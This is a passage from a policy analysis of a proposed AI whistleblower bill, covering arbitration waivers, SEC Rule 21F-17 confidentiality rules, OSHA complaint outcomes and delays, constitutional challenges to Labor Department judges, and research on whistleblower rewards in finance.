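Many employment contracts require disputes to go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury and hearings are usually closed to the public. The bill's ban on waivers covers any agreement that requires arbitration or mediation "prior to seeking relief" from the Labor Department or a court.

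The bill's explicit mention of arbitration is wise, because in *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012) the Supreme Court held that a consumer law's general ban on waivers did not stop a company from insisting on arbitration when the law never mentioned it. The word "prior" is a weaker choice. A lab could argue that the bill bars it from demanding arbitration only before the worker complains to OSHA, not afterwards, when the worker tries to move to federal court. This argument should fail, because the bill gives the worker a right to a jury trial and forbids contracts to alter that right. Sarbanes-Oxley rules out this argument by invalidating any pre-dispute agreement that requires arbitration of a claim under its whistleblower section.

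The bill would also leave a worker's other claims in arbitration. In *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019), a bank employee sued for sex discrimination and for retaliation under both Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. The Second Circuit sent the discrimination and Dodd-Frank claims to arbitration. The Sarbanes-Oxley claim could stay in court, but the judges dismissed it because she had not properly gone through the Labor Department first. An AI researcher with a retaliation claim and a separate contract dispute over shares might have to arbitrate the contract dispute while pursuing the retaliation claim elsewhere.

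### Rule 21F-17

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to "impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule. The SEC has also penalised companies merely for having a restrictive clause.

| Company | What the clause did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Threatened staff with dismissal if they discussed an internal investigation without permission from the company's lawyers | $130,000 |
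| Monolith Resources, 2023 | Let departing staff report to the government, but made them give up any whistleblower award | $225,000 |
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | Banned sharing confidential information with outsiders, with no exception for the SEC; made departing staff declare that they had filed no complaints before they could receive deferred pay | $10 million |

The SEC knew of no KBR employee whom the clause had stopped from reporting, and of no attempt by the company to enforce it. Monolith was a privately held energy company, so private AI labs cannot assume they are exempt from the rule. D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, used much the same pressure as OpenAI by making people sign before they could collect money tied to work they had already done.

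The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. An AI company's contract can comply by exempting such reports and still appear to forbid an engineer from telling the Attorney General that a model is dangerous.

### Should Congress copy the rule?

Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to include a similar rule. Their draft would forbid employers to impede or "discourage" protected reports, including by keeping any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" them. They argue that a ban on waivers helps people who know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute, but that a larger group stays silent because they believe the contract binds them.

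In support they cite *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (GAO-26-107650), a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The report covers how selected federal agencies act on reports of potential wrongdoing, so it is indirect evidence about AI companies' contracts and can't show how many AI employees have kept quiet because of one. OpenAI's exit agreement is better evidence that an unenforceable promise can still influence the person who made it. The METR employee later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, but thought that signing it had probably had some effect. Bullock and Arnold also accept that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even if the lawsuit would fail.

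AI companies have good reasons to want secrecy. A rival could save years of work by learning how a lab trains its models. OpenAI also cites the national security implications of its technology as a reason to keep banning the disclosure of trade secrets, except for protected disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley has said, in remarks published by his office, that he does not want to end companies' confidentiality either.

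A rule like the SEC's is compatible with all of this, because information can reach an official in confidence without reaching competitors. KBR satisfied the SEC by adding a short statement that employees could report possible violations to the government without asking the company's lawyers. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, makes a broader case for this approach in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), proposing whistleblower protection as a way to make companies answerable for algorithms that trade secrecy hides from outsiders.

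The draft has two weaknesses. First, the word "discourage" might cover ordinary security training that tells engineers never to email test results outside the company. Congress could fix this by publishing a standard exception and treating as lawful any contract that displays it prominently. Second, the draft needs someone to enforce it, because a worker who was only discouraged from reporting has lost no wages and has little to gain from a complaint. The fines that Gitau and colleagues propose apply to violations of the bill's ban on retaliation, so Congress would have to extend them to restrictive contracts.

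### Checking a contract clause

Suppose a lab asks a departing researcher to sign this clause, written here as an example:

> Employee will not disclose non-public information about the Company's models to any third party without the Company's written consent, except as required by law. Employee will not make any statement that could harm the Company's reputation. If Employee breaches this clause, the Company may cancel Employee's vested shares.

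| Question to ask | Answer for this clause |
|---|---|
| Does it ban criticism as well as disclosure? | Yes, including true statements based on public facts |
| Can the worker choose to report to the government? | Apparently not, since "required by law" covers a subpoena but not a voluntary letter to a senator |
| Can the worker report without telling the company? | No, the worker needs written consent |
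| Is there an exception for dangers that break no law? | No |
| Does it mention the trade-secret immunity? | No, so the lab may lose its claim to legal fees and extra damages |
| Does the worker have to give up an award or declare past complaints? | No |
| What can the company take? | Shares the worker has already earned |

The clause probably already violates Rule 21F-17, because it would stop the researcher from reporting securities fraud to the SEC. Under the AI bill, the lab could not rely on the clause to defeat a retaliation claim, but it could keep asking people to sign it. The rule that Gitau and colleagues propose would make the clause unlawful as soon as the lab used it.

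To fix it, the lab should delete the second and third sentences and replace "except as required by law" with a separate exception, such as "Employee may report a suspected violation of law, or a danger to the public, to any government agency or member of Congress without telling the Company." The lab should also add the notice about trade-secret immunity. With these changes, the lab could still sue a former employee who sold its training methods to a competitor.

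## How complaints at the Labor Department turn out

Even a researcher whose contract leaves them free to report a danger depends on the Labor Department if the lab retaliates. The AI whistleblower bill would send the researcher's complaint through the same process the department has used for airline whistleblowers since 2000 and securities whistleblowers since 2002. How those complaints turned out is the best available guide to how AI workers would do.

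### Outcomes in one year

The Labor Department is slow to publish results. In May 2026, the latest year on OSHA's statistics page was still fiscal 2023, which ended in September 2023. The table gives the figures for that year. A docketed case is one that OSHA accepted for investigation after screening.

| Fiscal 2023 | AIR21 | Sarbanes-Oxley | All statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases docketed | 64 | 106 | 3,243 |
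| Cases closed | 66 | 114 | 3,649 |
| Merit findings | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| Settlements | 9 | 17 | 868 |
| Withdrawals | 12 | 10 | 562 |
| Moves to federal court | 0 | 12 | 42 |
| Dismissals | 43 | 73 | 2,154 |
| Merit findings as a share of closed cases | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Merit findings and settlements as a share | 16.7% | 16.7% | 24.4% |

OSHA rarely finds that a complaint has merit, but 868 workers settled. OSHA counts a settlement as a positive outcome, according to GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). Of 114 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, 2 ended in merit findings and 17 in settlements, so 19, or about one in six, had positive outcomes.

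Employers have the most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose. Suppose a fired researcher has a message in which a manager admits that a safety report led to the dismissal. The lab sees OSHA's evidence before OSHA orders reinstatement, and would probably pay to settle at that point. OSHA would record the case as a settlement, so a very strong complaint would not count toward the merit rate.

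The settlement figures are also hard to interpret because the tables leave out the amounts. A worker who settled for a month's pay counts the same as one who got the job back. The tables also cover only OSHA's part of each case. Some of the 73 Sarbanes-Oxley workers whose complaints OSHA dismissed may have later won before an administrative law judge, and the tables don't show how the 12 who moved to court fared.

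The column for all statutes is a poor guide for AI workers because about 70% of those cases fall under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which does not use the aviation procedure. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by the employers' law firm Conn Maciel Carey, describes how that law works: once the Labor Department finds that a complaint has merit, its own lawyers decide whether to sue.

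These percentages also leave out people whose complaints never reached an investigator. OSHA received 14,125 complaints in fiscal 2025 and docketed 3,352, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. If a quarter of docketed cases end in a merit finding or a settlement, as in 2023, only about 6% of all complaints do. Many of the undocketed complaints had gone to the wrong agency, and OSHA has since changed its online form to redirect such complaints.

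### The early Sarbanes-Oxley cases

People expected much more of Sarbanes-Oxley. The law professor Cynthia Estlund called its whistleblower section the "gold standard", the phrase Bullock now uses for the AI bill. Richard Moberly, also a law professor, tested that optimism in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) by reading every Labor Department decision in cases from the law's first three years, more than 700 decisions.

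In that time 491 employees filed complaints. OSHA resolved 361 of the cases and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Administrative law judges then decided 93 appeals and found for the employee in 6, or 6.5%. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, the 361 were cases that reached a decision, so the 3.6% rate appears to leave out settlements.

Most of these workers lost before anyone considered why the employer had punished them. About two-thirds of those who lost at OSHA, and 95% of those who lost before a judge, did so because they didn't meet a legal requirement. Some worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Others had reported fraud in general terms, but officials wanted a specific link to securities. Missing the 90-day filing deadline accounted for 18% of the losses at OSHA and a third of those before judges. The AI bill appears to have the same deadline.

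When OSHA did consider causation, it found for the employee only 10.7% of the time, while the judges did so 55.6% of the time. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying a burden of proof that Congress had designed to favor workers, and suspected that its regulations and tight budget were partly to blame. The gap offers some support for this conclusion, but the judges' figure rests on about ten cases, and workers who went on to a hearing may have had better evidence.

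The senators' count, which Gitau and colleagues cite, is consistent with this pattern. It shows that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, or over 62%.

### After the 2010 amendments

Congress addressed several of these problems in the Dodd-Frank Act. The act extended coverage to subsidiaries, doubled the filing deadline, confirmed the right to a jury in federal court, and barred employers from forcing claims into arbitration. After these changes, workers should have lost less often on technical grounds.

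OSHA's merit rate has barely moved since. The table compares merit findings with dismissals and leaves out settlements, withdrawals and moves to court.

| Period | Merit findings | Decisions against the worker | Merit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three years, from Moberly | 13 | 348 | 3.6% |
| 2002 to May 2011, from OSHA data that the Center for Public Integrity (2011) obtained | 21 | 1,211 | 1.7% |
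| Fiscal 2018 to 2023, from OSHA | 9 | 466 | 1.9% |

The middle row is a little uncertain because its total is lower than the 25 merit findings that the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, had counted a year earlier, and a running total should not fall. Both counts give a rate of about 2%. OSHA dismissed 64% of the Sarbanes-Oxley cases it closed in fiscal 2023, so dismissals have not become rarer either.

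Moberly (2012) concluded in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* that win rates were still quite low ten years after the law passed. Workers also use the law less than they once did. OSHA completed 252 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in fiscal 2005 and 153 in 2011, according to its older tables, but only 114 in 2023. Some workers may have sued directly under Dodd-Frank instead, at least until the Supreme Court restricted those suits in 2018. Others may not have filed because they had heard that complainants rarely win.

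The amendments may still have helped people in ways these figures don't capture. An employee of a subsidiary can now seek a settlement that the company would once have refused to consider. And from 2018 to 2023, 89 of 803 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, or 11%, moved to federal court, where a jury could hear them. OSHA's merit findings don't include the outcomes of those 89 cases. But there is no sign that the amendments changed how OSHA decides the cases it keeps.

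### Sixty days on paper

AIR21 and Sarbanes-Oxley give OSHA 60 days to investigate. OSHA's outcome tables don't show how long investigations took, so the best figures cover all statutes together, some of which allow 30 or 90 days. The average time to close an investigation rose from 150 days in early 2010 to 279 in early 2020, according to an inspector general's report described by The Daily Beast. If a Sarbanes-Oxley investigation took 279 days, the worker could have moved the case to federal court more than three months before OSHA finished.

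The worst figures come from the region that includes California, where an AI worker is most likely to file. An OSHA investigator there had blown the whistle, alleging that the whistleblower programme was failing the people it was supposed to protect. *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020), by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, examined 75 cases, all but one from that region. It found that 66 of them had run past the legal time limit, by an average of 634 days. It found no misconduct and no sign that officials favoured employers.

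The investigator had picked 15 of those cases, and they were slower than the rest. Of the 60 cases chosen at random, 52 were late, by roughly 580 days on average. In 2015 the region had gone from six investigators to three, and each had an average of 87 open cases.

Investigations were often incomplete even when they took a long time. Auditors found at least one missing step in 72 of the 75 files. Some of these steps were paperwork, such as a supervisor's review, but in 40 cases investigators had failed to identify or contact witnesses properly. That could ruin an AI worker's complaint, because testimony from colleagues who heard a manager grumble about a safety report may be the only evidence of why the lab fired the report's author. OSHA agreed with 59% of the errors the auditors identified and disputed some of the others.

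Earlier audits had found the same faults elsewhere, though their samples differ too much for an exact comparison:

- In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that investigators lacked the skills and resources to do their jobs, as Federal News Network's *Government slams DoL program to protect whistleblowers* (2010) reported.
- The same year the inspector general found that about 80% of investigations had skipped an essential step. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program* adds that 2% of the complaints had ended in a merit finding.
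- In 2015 only 18% of sampled investigations were incomplete, but 72% of investigations nationwide were late, by an average of 163 days, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General.

OSHA told the auditors that its deadlines are not binding, since courts let it finish investigations late. It also said the deadlines "do not realistically reflect the complexities of the investigative process". Sixty days is indeed little time to notify a lab, wait 20 days for its reply, interview a dozen people and read a technical evaluation. But the worker has no salary during the investigation, and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2020) warned that delay also leads to lost evidence and witnesses.

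In 2016, OSHA's California region tried letting workers who had filed complaints under any of 19 whistleblower laws ask the agency to stop investigating and issue its findings, so that they could go to a judge sooner. Congress could give employees of AI companies the same option, which would help those who have strong evidence and gain little from a slow investigation.

### Fewer investigators

The delays have recently shortened. Special teams worked through the oldest cases in fiscal 2025, and the average age of a pending case fell from 187 days to 151, according to OSHA. That is still about two and a half times the 60-day limit, and the total time will be longer because these cases were still open.

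OSHA doesn't seem to expect the improvement to last. Its target for fiscal 2026 was an average age of 260 days, and it planned to complete 2,574 cases, about a fifth fewer than the 3,245 it finished in 2025. These targets may be cautious, since OSHA easily beat its 2025 target of 300 days, but it also has fewer people.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower staff (full-time equivalent) | Budget |
|---|---|---|
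| 2023 | 145 | $22.5 million |
| 2024 | 130 | $22.5 million |
| 2025 | 114 | $26.0 million |
| 2026 | 114 | $22.5 million |
| 2027 (requested) | 76 | $16.7 million |

The budget document gives 114 staff for 2025 in one place and 141 in another. Conn Maciel Carey also uses 114 and says that investigators' caseloads keep growing.

The drop in 2027 comes mainly from a reorganisation. The Trump administration proposed moving 38 staff and the enforcement of 24 whistleblower laws, including the aviation and securities ones, from OSHA to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. OSHA would keep only complaints under the 1970 workplace safety act. Since the AI bill sends complaints to the Secretary of Labor, the new office would presumably handle them too.

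Richard Miller, a former Democratic congressional aide, says in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) that the transferred cases "are going to rot". The transfer alone does not justify that prediction, because complaints under the 24 laws make up about 30% of the total and would get a third of the staff. The risk is that fraud cases probably take longer than workplace safety ones, and that the office would also handle discrimination by federal contractors and complaints from the department's own employees. Labour lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the department could probably make the change without Congress, although Congress controls the funding.

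### The challenge to agency judges

It is now uncertain whether the Labor Department's judges can decide a case that gets past the investigation. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager the SEC had accused of misleading investors, was entitled to a jury. The SEC had fined him $300,000 after a hearing before its own judge. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "suits at common law". The Court reasoned that the SEC's claim resembled a common-law action for fraud and that courts of law traditionally imposed fines meant to punish.

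An employer could make a similar argument in a retaliation case, because a wrongful dismissal claim resembles a contract or personal injury claim and compensatory damages are a traditional remedy at law. The Labor Department would reply that Congress created a new public right, as it did with the workplace safety fines that the Supreme Court upheld in *Atlas Roofing* (1977). In *Jarkesy*, the Court left that decision standing but read it narrowly.

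In a related case in 2025, *Sun Valley Orchards v. Department of Labor*, the Third Circuit held that a farm accused of breaking its promises to foreign seasonal workers was entitled to have a federal court, rather than the department's judges, decide whether it owed penalties and back wages. If that reasoning stands, employers will try to extend it to whistleblower cases. The AI bill would be an easier target than AIR21 because its double back pay looks more like a punishment than AIR21's single back pay.

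If a ruling went against the department's judges, an AI worker could still move to federal court. Airline workers don't have that option under AIR21, so they could be left without any tribunal able to award damages until Congress provided one. OSHA could still investigate and encourage settlements, which is how most successful complainants get anything now, but employers would have less reason to settle if no judge could rule against them.

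A separate argument is that the judges' protection from dismissal is unconstitutional. The appeals court in *Jarkesy* had also held this about SEC judges, because the officials who had to approve their removal were themselves protected from dismissal. The Supreme Court did not decide that question. The Ninth Circuit had upheld the Labor Department judges' protection in *Decker Coal v. Pehringer* (2021), but in February 2025 the Justice Department told Congress it would no longer defend this kind of layered protection.

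A court that agreed with the challengers might keep the judges but strike down their protection from removal, which would leave them more exposed to political pressure. Employers can also raise these objections in federal court before the agency rules, under *Axon v. FTC* (2023). SpaceX has already halted labour board cases against it this way. A rich AI company could do the same to a dismissed engineer's case, and the engineer would have to wait while the separation-of-powers dispute was litigated.

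### Would AI workers do better?

Investigators need little technical knowledge to decide why a lab dismissed someone, because they can read drafts of a performance review as easily at an AI company as at a railway. They need much more to judge whether a tester reasonably believed that a model posed a substantial and specific danger. Most workers who filed early complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lost on legal questions of that kind.

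The precedent from finance is discouraging. Six years after Sarbanes-Oxley passed, the consultancy Fulcrum Inquiry (2008) complained that the Labor Department's judges typically lacked the business or accounting background to understand the law's accounting provisions. Moberly thought officials had read the statute narrowly partly because it was new and workers were testing its limits. The AI bill would also be new and contain untested phrases.

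The Labor Department can be slow to adapt to a new law, as it was with the money-laundering law of 2020, the closest model for the AI bill's enforcement section. The department's interim rule on procedures, *29 CFR Part 1992 (AMLA Interim Final Rule)* (2025), came four years after the law passed, and OSHA was still planning a guide for its investigators in 2026. In the law's first three years, OSHA closed 21 cases, with 11 dismissals, 7 withdrawals, 3 settlements and no merit findings. Those numbers are too small to prove much about the law, but they suggest that OSHA might receive about ten AI complaints a year, spread across the country, which would be too few for any investigator to learn the subject.

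Many AI engineers could pay a lawyer to write the complaint properly, and a large potential award makes it easier to find one who will wait for payment. The labs have reason to settle because a hearing could expose internal messages and test results, but they can also afford to fight for years.

According to OSHA's figures for fiscal 2018 to 2023, merit findings and settlements made up 20.5% of outcomes under Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers staff at listed companies, and 23.8% under the law protecting truck drivers and other commercial transport workers. Staff at listed companies are probably better paid than truck drivers, yet they did slightly worse at OSHA. They were, however, more likely to move to federal court, at 11% against 3%. Money may matter most in that move, because a worker who can pay for a lawsuit does not have to accept a slow or uninformed investigation. Freelance testers and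 junior staff would find a lawsuit harder to pay for.

Moberly suggested three replacements for OSHA's investigation: an immediate lawsuit, a hearing before a Labor Department judge from the start, or an investigation by a specialist agency such as the SEC. AI has no regulator comparable to the SEC, so the last idea would need adapting. The Labor Department could send every AI complaint to one small national team, which could consult the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on technical questions. The department would still decide whether retaliation occurred. It would need extra money to do this well. On the 2025 figures, the whistleblower programme spends about $8,000 per completed case, which would not pay for much expert advice on a model's behaviour.

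## What protection and rewards have achieved in finance

The Labor Department's records show how retaliation complaints end, but not whether the law brings more wrongdoing to light. Finance offers the best evidence on that question because Congress tried two approaches there. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees who reported fraud but paid them nothing, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added awards. Research since then suggests that paying whistleblowers brings out useful information. It is much less clear that a legal right to complain of retaliation does so on its own.

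### How the SEC pays for tips

The SEC pays only for tips that help it win a case with more than $1 million in sanctions. Whistleblowers must volunteer information from their own knowledge or analysis before the agency asks about the subject. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers who qualify share between 10% and 30% of the money collected in the case.

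The award is a share of what the SEC collects, which may be far less than what it imposes. If the SEC fines a company $40 million but collects only $8 million, the award will be between $800,000 and $2.4 million. In one case in fiscal 2025, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money.

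Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that whistleblowers should get the full 30% if that comes to $5 million or less and nothing counts against them. For larger awards, it considers how important the information was, how much the person helped and whether they used the company's internal reporting system. It pays less to people who waited unreasonably long, took part in the misconduct or interfered with internal reporting. The SEC pays awards from a fund it fills with sanctions from lawbreakers, so Congress does not have to approve the money each year.

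A whistleblower can report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, but must reveal their identity to the agency before it pays them. The SEC also keeps whistleblowers' identities out of its published orders. In April 2026 it awarded more than $50 million to someone who had helped early in an investigation of a company that misled investors about one of its units. The order named neither the person nor the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

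Dodd-Frank also bans retaliation against people who report to the SEC, and Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using contracts to prevent such reports. The programme therefore offers payment, secrecy and protection together, so it is hard to tell which of them persuades people to report. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, runs a similar scheme. It recently awarded more than $11 million to 14 people, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026).

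### Tips, awards and delays

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The same two sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips received the year before, so tips from everyone else rose from about 11,000 to 15,000. The agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

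Awards have been much less steady. The 2024 total comes from the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). The 2026 figures come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, which Smoak (2026) wrote for a firm that represents whistleblowers.

| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
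| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

These totals are a poor measure of the quality of recent tips, because an award usually comes years after the tip and a few large awards can make up much of a year's total. The $50 million award made up nearly a third of the 2026 total. Smoak thinks the SEC has become stingier but still strongly supports the programme. Outten & Golden note that the agency lost 17% of its staff in fiscal 2025.

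Advocates for whistleblowers are more critical. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, the SEC rejected all 24 award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Later in the year, Whistleblower Network News complained that the average award had fallen to a historic low. By then, 25 people had received more than $88 million, or about $3.5 million each, well above the 2025 average. Even without the $50 million award, the average was about $1.6 million.

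The complaint about delay is stronger. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million, nearly three times what it awarded that year, largely because it was still paying awards from earlier years. Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill in 2025 that would generally give the SEC one year to make an initial decision on a claim. A long wait weakens the incentive to report, particularly for someone who has lost a salary and cannot tell whether an award will come or how large it will be.

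The SEC does not publish an annual figure for money recovered because of tips. In fiscal 2026 it obtained orders for $1.095 billion and returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 investors (SEC, 2026), but those figures cover all its enforcement. If no award exceeded the 30% cap, the sanctions in the whistleblower cases behind the $2.2 billion in awards that Bullock and Arnold reported came to roughly $7.3 billion or more. Some of that money would have been recovered without any whistleblower.

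### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known study of how fraud comes to light covers the years before the SEC's award programme. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 alleged frauds, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it.

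Companies themselves revealed about a third of the frauds. Of the rest, employees exposed 17%, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Employees had an advantage because they could learn about a fraud while doing their ordinary jobs.

The method probably undercounts employees. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the events that exposed a fraud, so for Enron they counted a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive who became famous as the whistleblower. They acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists they credited. They also could not include undiscovered frauds.

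The study looked closely at 27 cases that employees had exposed. In ten of them, the employee stayed anonymous. Among those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, forced out or given significantly different work. Many said they would not report again.

Financial rewards seem to have led more employees to report fraud. The False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep 15–30% of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after accounting for heavier regulation and flatter hierarchies, either of which might have made reporting easier. In three settled cases, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

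The healthcare finding is persuasive but rests on few cases. The percentages imply that only about twenty of the frauds were in healthcare, so a few different outcomes would have changed the result noticeably. Healthcare workers may also differ from bankers in ways the study did not measure, such as their professional duty to patients.

### What a whistleblower adds to a case

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) tested whether tips add to what investigators would soon have found anyway. The study combined government records of employees' allegations with American enforcement cases over misleading financial reports. Cases that involved a whistleblower ended in higher penalties for companies and employees, and in longer prison sentences for executives. Regulators also began proceedings sooner in these cases.

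The size of whistleblowers' effect on penalties is uncertain. Carrier Management (2014) reported an early estimate that whistleblowers had added $21.27 billion to penalties of $70.13 billion between 1978 and 2012. According to the National Law Review, a December 2014 draft put the extra amount at just over $16 billion, from 145 cases with a whistleblower. The draft also found that whistleblowers lengthened the enforcement process by ten months on average, perhaps because they gave investigators more to look into.

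The study's main weakness is that employees may be more likely to speak up about the worst frauds, which would bring heavy penalties even if no one spoke up. The researchers adjusted for the number and type of violations, among other things, but could not measure everything that makes a fraud serious. Their sample also contains only cases in which the government took action, so it cannot show how many tips led to no action.

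Compliance Week's *Study* notes that almost all of these cases predate large SEC awards. The findings are therefore about the value of inside information, regardless of why people provided it.

In a 2017 article in *The Accounting Review*, Jaron Wilde examined how companies behave after an employee makes an allegation, using retaliation complaints that employees had filed with OSHA under Sarbanes-Oxley. For at least two years after a complaint, the companies involved showed fewer signs of misreporting and avoided tax less aggressively, compared with similar companies.

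If Wilde is right, OSHA's low merit rate understates what complaints achieve, since a company may clean up its accounts even when the worker loses. But a company that has just had a scandal may replace its managers or attract closer attention from auditors even without a complaint. Companies that behave unusually badly one year also tend to look more normal the next.

### Separating protection from payment

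Sarbanes-Oxley protected whistleblowers years before the SEC began paying awards, so its effects should show what protection achieves on its own. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 18% of frauds before the law and 13% afterwards. They suggest that keeping a job is a small benefit to someone whose colleagues shun them, and none if the company goes bankrupt after the fraud comes out.

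That comparison is too weak to show that protection failed. The data end in 2004, only two years after the law passed. Congress and regulators also gave auditors new duties around the same time, and the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. Because the shares add up to 100%, the employees' share could fall even if just as many employees came forward.

In a 2022 article in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that Dodd-Frank made accounting fraud 12–22% less likely at the companies it affected most, relative to companies that already faced similar laws in some states. Those state laws paid people who exposed fraud against the state, including fraud by companies whose shares the state's pension funds owned.

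Their study is the best evidence that an award programme can prevent fraud as well as expose it. However, researchers only see fraud that somebody catches. Dodd-Frank also strengthened protection at the same time as it introduced awards, so the estimate reflects the combined effect of both.

Two other studies come closer to isolating a single factor. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied increases in state unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly without rewarding anyone for reporting. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with OSHA. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Aiyesha Dey also studied appeals court decisions that made False Claims Act lawsuits more rewarding. After those decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlements.

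| Study | What differed between the groups | What the comparison can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues, by industry | Whether a reward was likely to be available | Payment, if healthcare is otherwise similar |
| Dyck and colleagues, before and after 2002 | Protection, along with new rules for auditors and analysts | Neither |
| Call and colleagues | Whether a whistleblower was involved | Neither |
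| Wilde | Whether an employee had filed a complaint | Neither |
| Berger and Lee | How much Dodd-Frank changed for the company | Payment and protection together |
| Heese and Pérez-Cavazos | Size of unemployment benefits | The cost of losing a job |
| Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos | Expected reward from a lawsuit | Payment |

The unemployment study's results may differ from the disappointing figures for Sarbanes-Oxley because a worker can count on unemployment benefits within weeks, while a retaliation claim may take years and will probably fail at OSHA. People who fear losing their income may respond to protection only if they expect to receive it in time. The evidence is indirect, since a warehouse worker reporting a blocked fire exit faces a different decision from an accountant reporting the finance chief.

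### Do rewards bring weak tips?

Companies have long argued that large rewards encourage people to send in rumours and exaggerations. The argument has some support, because SEC staff have to deal with thousands of tips that lead nowhere. In fiscal 2025 the agency granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. It also barred five people from the programme for repeatedly making frivolous claims.

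Most of those denials do not show that the tips were false. The SEC also refuses awards when its staff never used the information, the person came forward only after an official request, or the information was not original. It is also unfair to compare 48 awards with 27,000 tips, because the awards mostly relate to tips from earlier years and the SEC pays only in cases worth more than $1 million.

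Dyck and colleagues tested the objection that rewards attract weak claims by comparing shareholder lawsuits across industries. They counted a suit as frivolous if a court dismissed it or it settled for less than $3 million, and found a smaller share of frivolous suits in healthcare, where rewards were available. This only partly answers the objection, because shareholders' lawyers filed these suits, not the employees who could earn a reward. The study by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos is a better test. It found that the share of lawsuits that settled rose with bigger rewards, when it should have fallen if those rewards mainly attracted weak claims.

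Rewards can also tempt someone to wait while a fraud grows, since a larger fraud means a larger penalty and a larger award. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025, though fear of losing a job could also explain such delays.

Another worry is that payment attracts greedy people or discourages those who would report out of conscience. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers some recent evidence about motives. It examines 30 cases drawn at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020, across 15 industries. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. Money played some part in 27% of the cases, even though rewards were rarely available. The paper also cites a 2010 study in which people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act gave integrity, justice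 and altruism as their main reasons, although they stood to receive a share of the money.

People have good reasons to describe their own motives generously, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to try to correct for this. They acknowledge a bigger problem, which is that their sample consists of famous people who did report, so it cannot show what would have persuaded the colleagues who stayed silent. About 43% of the cases also involved government bodies, where neither the SEC's rewards nor its rules would apply.

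### Do rewards undercut internal reporting?

When the SEC was writing its award rules, many companies asked it to require employees to report internally first. They argued that rewards would otherwise lead employees to bypass the compliance departments that Sarbanes-Oxley had encouraged companies to build. They also argued that a company can often fix a problem faster than a regulator can investigate it. The SEC refused because some employees would be reporting to the people responsible for the fraud. Instead, it made internal reporting a reason to increase an award. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had received it on the date of the internal report.

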